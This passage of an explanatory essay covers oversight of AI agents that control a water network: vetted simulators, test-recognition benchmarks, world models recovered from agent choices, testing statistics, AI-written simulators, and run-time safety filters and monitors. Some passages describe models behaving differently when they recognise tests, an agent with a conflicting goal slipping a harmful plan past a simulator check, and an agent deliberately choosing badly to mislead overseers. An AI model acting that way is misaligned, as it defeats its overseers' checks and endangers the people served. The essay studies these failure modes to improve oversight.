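An accurate limit on the whole town's response would be enough for a small price change that the utility can quickly reverse. Utilities could test this by publishing, before each new tariff, the highest demand they think it could cause. If demand stayed below the limit in 59 independent cases, they could be 95 percent confident that such limits fail less than 5 percent of the time. About one result in ten should fall beyond the bad end of Vivalt's ranges, so those ranges aren't meant to be that safe. If the limits held, it would be hard to justify keeping agents out of pricing altogether. If they often failed, even supporters of learned models should want a trial before every change.

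For decisions about a single household, such as whether to cut off its supply over an unpaid bill, the utility would need a simulation that predicts that household's choices about money nearly as well as the household's own past choices do. Park and colleagues' simulations predicted such choices no better than the sample average did. It would be simpler for the utility to telephone the household and ask.

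## Whether people can oversee an agent by checking its simulator

A water utility can phone a household before cutting off its water, but its engineers can't review every command an agent sends. An agent that sets the pumps every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, and a software agent might make that many in a morning. Scalable oversight is the researchers' term for the problem of supervising AI systems that work faster than people or have learned more than they have. One solution is for people to check a simulator carefully, then have a program use it to check each of the agent's actions. This helps only if the simulator's fidelity is easier to check than the agent.

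### Why a simulator might be easier to check

An EPANET model of a water network doesn't change while an engineer reads it. Engineers can also compare its predictions, such as 41 psi at the hospital at six o'clock, with gauge readings, which they can't do with an agent's weights. They can do this work before the agent controls any pumps, and they can use the same simulator to check next year's agent. However, a new agent may take the network into conditions where nobody has tested the simulator.

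Another advantage of EPANET is that it can't behave differently when somebody is testing it, as an AI model might if it recognized the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.50, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. On a 2025 benchmark, models had scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work.

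A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently during one, and Li and colleagues measured only recognition. But they cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

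This is a serious problem for TEST. If a language-model agent can tell EPANET's noise-free pressures from the noisy readings of real gauges, its behaviour in the simulator may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the town. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) point out in *AI in a vat* that an agent meets the world only through its inputs and outputs, so it could not distinguish reality from a simulation that reproduced the relationship between them exactly. Developers could in principle build such a simulation, but EPANET is far from that accurate.

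CHECK largely avoids the problem because it simulates the command, and a pump command has the same simulated effect whether or not the agent has recognised a test.

### A capable agent has its own model

STRICT assumes that people can decide which model an agent plans with. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this doubtful for general agents. It proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and that people can recover that model just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

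The method relies on forced choices. Suppose a remote-controlled valve sticks and closes on only 70 percent of commands. Somebody gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can start pump A and then have the valve close at most $k$ times in 50 attempts, or it can start pump B and then have the valve close more than $k$ times. A fully competent agent chooses pump B when $k$ is 34 or less and pump A when $k$ is 35 or more. Because it switches at 35, which is 70 percent of 50, its choices reveal how often the valve works.

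Real agents make mistakes, so the recovered probability $\hat P$ may differ from the true probability $P$. Suppose that for every goal with up to $n$ parts, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The valve goal has 101 parts, two for each attempt and one for the choice of pump. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.001, such as a burst, the same formula allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore be this competent without having learned anything useful about bursts.

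The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, fixed rules and no dead ends, and that the agent can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings or act partly at random, and to agents that can pursue a narrower range of goals. Agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the world's probabilities.

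A simple search program that plans only with EPANET can still satisfy STRICT. The model that people would recover from its choices is EPANET's, and the program can plan well only where EPANET is accurate. But a language-model agent that handles pumps, bills and complaints has already learned its own model, and connecting it to EPANET doesn't remove that model. The theorem shows only that this model exists, but an engineer who saw the agent run EPANET before each decision couldn't rule out that the agent was planning with its own model. STRICT is therefore workable for narrow planners such as the one behind ACAS X, but hard to enforce on the general agents that worry its supporters most.

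CHECK doesn't depend on where a plan came from. It is weakest when the agent has learned something the simulator leaves out. Suppose the agent has inferred from repair records that the old main is corroded, while EPANET still models it as sound. An agent that works as intended would warn the engineers, but one with a conflicting goal could propose hard pumping, and the plan would pass the check.

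Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use the recovered model where they have no good model of their own, since it becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. The utility could compare it with EPANET and send engineers wherever the two disagree. So far the method has worked in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, where it recovered the rules well on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. It also requires the agent to try, because an agent that deliberately chose badly would produce a false model. Even an honest agent might reveal little about rare events, which matter most for safety.

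### How much testing can show

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, with 95 percent confidence, after a perfect record:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the first two rows of this table, and the rest follow from the formula.

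| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | One in a million |

Commercial aviation has an even stricter target for its most serious failures, one per billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours without a failure. The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator.

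Simulated trials are cheap, and a few real ones can correct their bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulation set up to match. They then run many more in simulation alone. If $Y_i$ is the real result of paired trial $i$ and $f_i$ is the simulated one, their estimate of the real success rate is, in its simplest form,

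$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}},$$

where $N$ is the number of extra simulated trials and $n$ the number of pairs.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95 percent of a very large number of simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, it fails five times in both versions and another five times only in reality. The correction is −5 points, so the estimate is 90 percent. The five disagreements give the correction a variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ per run, and the usual 95 percent margin is

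$$1.96\sqrt{0.0475/100} = 0.043,$$

or 4.3 points. Using the 100 real runs alone, the estimate would also be 90 percent, but with a margin of 5.9 points. Reaching 4.3 points without the simulator would take about 190 real runs.

The savings in practice were smaller. Badithela and colleagues used a stricter kind of margin that holds for small samples, and tested robot policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The method saved about a quarter of the real trials for one policy and a fifth for another. When they dropped the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions, the simulated results no longer tracked the real ones, and the method saved nothing. The method helps only if the differences between simulated and real results vary less than the real results do.

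It doesn't solve the problem of rare harm either. Suppose the simulator shows no harm in a million runs, and 100 paired real runs also end well. The simulator could still miss harm in up to 3 percent of cases, and another million simulated runs wouldn't change that.

Checking fidelity has one advantage over counting failures, because a gauge shows how far off a prediction was. The 90 hydrant readings were consistent with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.6 psi. If those errors follow a bell curve, EPANET will overestimate the pressure by more than 5 psi about once in 1,100 cases, and by more than 7.6 psi about once in a million. By adding a margin of 7.6 psi, the utility could apparently learn from 90 readings what would otherwise take 3 million trials.

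However, 90 readings can't show whether the curve keeps its shape so far from the average. They also provide no information about a burst main, which the curve doesn't cover. Measuring fidelity is therefore an efficient way to control ordinary errors, but for rare events people still have to rely on an argument about what could go wrong.

### Small simulators and readable ones

People can make that argument only if they understand the simulator, but a simulator they can understand may be too slow to use. Rosas and colleagues study this conflict mathematically, asking which world model people should build when many different ones would give an agent exactly the same experience.

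One way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike. Suppose the town has two identical backup pumps, and the agent can ask only for "one pump" or "both". A model can then replace "pump A is broken" and "pump B is broken" with "one pump is broken" without changing the result of any request the agent can make. The model is still readable, but an engineer can no longer use it to find out which pump to repair.

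Some models can shrink further, but only if their internal "probabilities" can be negative. Their final predictions are still ordinary probabilities. An engineer can understand a 20 percent chance that a valve is shut, but not a −20 percent chance. People also can't run such a model step by step to see one possible course of events, so it would be of little use for reconstructing an accident.

Some other models can run backwards, so after a simulated burst an engineer could work out which earlier states and commands probably led to it. Not every model can do this, and Rosas and colleagues conclude that no single model is best for every purpose. Their results concern models that reproduce an agent's experience exactly, which EPANET doesn't, so they don't show that every fast simulator is unreadable. But they suggest that the utility may need both a fast simulator for checking commands and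 a readable one for investigating what went wrong, and somebody would have to make sure the two agree.

In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools to help, for example by showing reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. It hopes a small team could then oversee a much larger fleet of agents.

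People miss errors in specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 problems from a test for AI, each with a formal specification and a program that serve as the correct answer. The review and the proofs together confirmed errors in 22 of the problems, and the error rate was highest among the easy ones. Human review and attempts at proof also tended to catch different mistakes. Both methods caught the fault in only three of 14 problems with faulty specifications.

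AI cannot yet reliably replace people in writing specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on programs that contained bugs. Only about a third to a half of the grammatically valid specifications matched the requirements. GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid specifications than the other models, but only about a third of those matched. If a utility let an AI write its pressure limits, the limits could be wrong even if the proof that they are met is flawless.

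### When an AI writes the simulator

AI can also write the simulator, which would make vetted models practical in many more places. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that a language model is hard to inspect when it predicts what happens next itself, but if it writes a program to make the predictions, people can read the program, rerun it and test it separately. This is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

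Checking whether a simulator reproduces past records is the obvious test, but it can miss errors, as *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows. In one set of records, every loan applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. An AI-written simulator ignored the recorded times and always assumed one day, so it matched the records perfectly. When somebody asked what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the simulator still added a day.

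They collected what-if questions about factories, computer operations, pharmacies and loans, and had simulators written by two Claude models answer them. The simulators gave 277 wrong answers, about 4.4 percent of the total. Rejecting every simulator that failed to reproduce the relevant records still left 207 of these. Their method tests the kind of change that the question asks about. For the loan question, it would lengthen another applicant's form-filling time and check that the result changes and that nothing changes before that moment. This method left five wrong answers while accepting about 80 percent of all answers.

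The utility could do the same with EPANET. Before trusting a prediction about closing one valve, a program could close a similar valve in the simulation and check that water is still conserved and that pressures change only after the valve moves. This would expose a simulator in which valves have no effect, though it wouldn't prove the prediction right. When conditions change, the method may reject every answer. This happened when Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team and none of the simulators matched the new records.

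A rule missing from a simulator is harder to notice than one it applies wrongly. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, had language models write the rules of board games as programs, which a planner then used to choose its moves. One game had a tie-break rule that decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could score perfectly on a test of random games, but a planner that used it lost 1.6 games for every one it won.

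If a rule comes up in a fraction $r$ of random games, and testers check $N$ games, the average harm from leaving it out is

$$c\,(1-r)^N,$$

where $c$ is the cost of playing without the rule and $(1-r)^N$ is the chance that the test misses it. With $r = 0.025$, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60 percent of the time and a test of 100 games misses it 8 percent of the time. If the rule came up in one random game in 10,000, 100 games would miss it 99 percent of the time.

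More examples didn't repair the program. The language models were good at coding rules they were given, but they didn't infer the missing rule from the games. Changing the test worked better. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín built to fool the test, 2,000 random games didn't reveal the error, but replacing one of them with a game played by a strong planner did.

The utility should therefore test an AI-written simulator on schedules like those the agent will propose, as well as on ordinary days from the logs. Engineers should also spend much of their review looking for what the simulator leaves out. If the documents never mention a relief valve, an AI that writes the hydraulic model from them will probably omit it, and the code may still look sensible. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a small mistake in assigning parameters can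 produce a program that runs normally but simulates the wrong system.

### Monitors and backups

Even a simulator that was right in January may be wrong by June. Engineers therefore add safeguards that work while the agent is running, which Hobbs and colleagues call run time assurance. A typical system works like this:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. A safety filter predicts the worst state that the command could lead to before the next decision.
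3. The filter checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over, or the filter changes the command just enough to make it safe.
5. A run-time monitor compares the new readings with the predictions, and calls in the backup if they differ too much.

The backup controller doesn't need to be as capable as the agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The agent may be too complicated to verify, but it has control only while the simple, verified backup could still take over safely.

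The third step matters because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The toy tank has the same problem if its pump takes an hour to start. The tank must always hold at least 200 cubic metres, and the town draws up to 120 an hour. With the pump off and 250 in the tank, the level is acceptable now but could fall to 130 before any water arrives. The backup can guarantee the minimum only if the tank holds at least 320 when it takes over. If the agent's command would leave the pump off for another hour, the filter has to allow for that hour of demand plus the hour the pump takes to start, so it approves the command only when the tank holds at least 440.

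An automatic recovery system on an American F-16 fighter jet shows how well this can work. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed a good model of how an F-16 flies, but it didn't need to predict what the pilot would do or why.

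A strong argument for overseeing agents with a filter is that it works the same however complicated the agent becomes. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers needn't verify the filter again when the agent changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is more cautious, and calls for missed alarms, delays and the ability to recover to be checked together whenever the policy, monitor or backup changes. Both can be right, because a proof inside the model covers any agent, but a new agent may spend more time in places where the sensors or the model are poor.

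Such filters can also be too strict. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that they usually allow a command only if the backup could take over at a fixed time soon afterwards. A car may be able to cross a narrow bridge safely but have nowhere to stop on it, so the filter would block it from starting to cross.

### Alarms that come too late

The filter's guarantee can fail when reality differs from its model by more than the model allows. Suppose the tank holds 450 cubic metres, and the filter lets the agent leave the pump off for another hour. Then a televised match ends, and the town starts drawing 200 cubic metres an hour instead of the assumed maximum of 120. If the monitor reads the level once an hour, it raises the alarm when the tank is down to 250 cubic metres. The pump takes another hour to start, and by then only 50 remain.

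A monitor that reads the level every five minutes would do much better, only because it would detect the same error sooner. It would flag the excess demand after five minutes, when the tank still held about 433. The level would be about 233 when the pump came on, and it would keep falling because the pump delivers only 150 an hour. But the town would have an hour and 40 minutes from the alarm to reduce demand before the level fell below 200.

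Cars have much less time. *Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small model car in 2,000 scenes of crossing traffic. In 309 of them, the car had a crash that braking could have prevented. The study compared alarms using 15 measures based on distance and speed with alarms based on how hard the car's planner was working to stay clear of obstacles. Together the alarms gave a useful warning in 231 of the 309 cases. An alarm also sounded in the other 78, but the best one typically came 0.05 seconds too late for braking to help. Delaying the sensors by a tenth of a second tripled the number of preventable crashes.

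In 85 cases only the planner-based alarm was early enough, and when Chahine and colleagues reran those scenes with full braking from the moment it sounded, the car avoided 82 of the crashes. But a utility or carmaker that reported only whether its monitor noticed each problem, and not when, could claim a perfect record on all 309.

Some errors leave no time to intervene. Wang and colleagues note that a backup helps only while the system is still controllable, and can't undo a collision or respond to a hazard that no sensor detects. No sensor detects the corroded main until it bursts, and the burst can't be undone. The backup can then shut the valves and limit the flooding, but the hospital will need its own tank. In software, a sent email or a cleared payment can't be undone either, so a check before the action is more useful than any monitor.

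People can also ruin a working monitor by changing its settings. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that raising an alarm's threshold just to reduce interruptions can hide declining safety. A monitor that checks every hour and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of its checks raises about 88 false alarms a year, and operators who keep finding nothing wrong will want fewer. Capping the rate of false alarms doesn't by itself limit how many real problems the monitor misses, so the utility has to measure both.

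People have the best chance of catching a simulator's errors when the environment changes slowly. As deposits build up in a main, EPANET's overestimate of the water pressure at the hospital might grow from 1 psi to 4 over a year. Engineers who plot the error each week would see this long before it passed the 5 psi they allow for. But correcting the simulator creates a version they haven't vetted. If a utility recalibrates its simulator every night, as happens with a digital twin, no engineer will review every version. The utility would need to test each one automatically, comparing its predictions with a fixed set of past hydrant readings and checking that it rejects some dangerous schedules.
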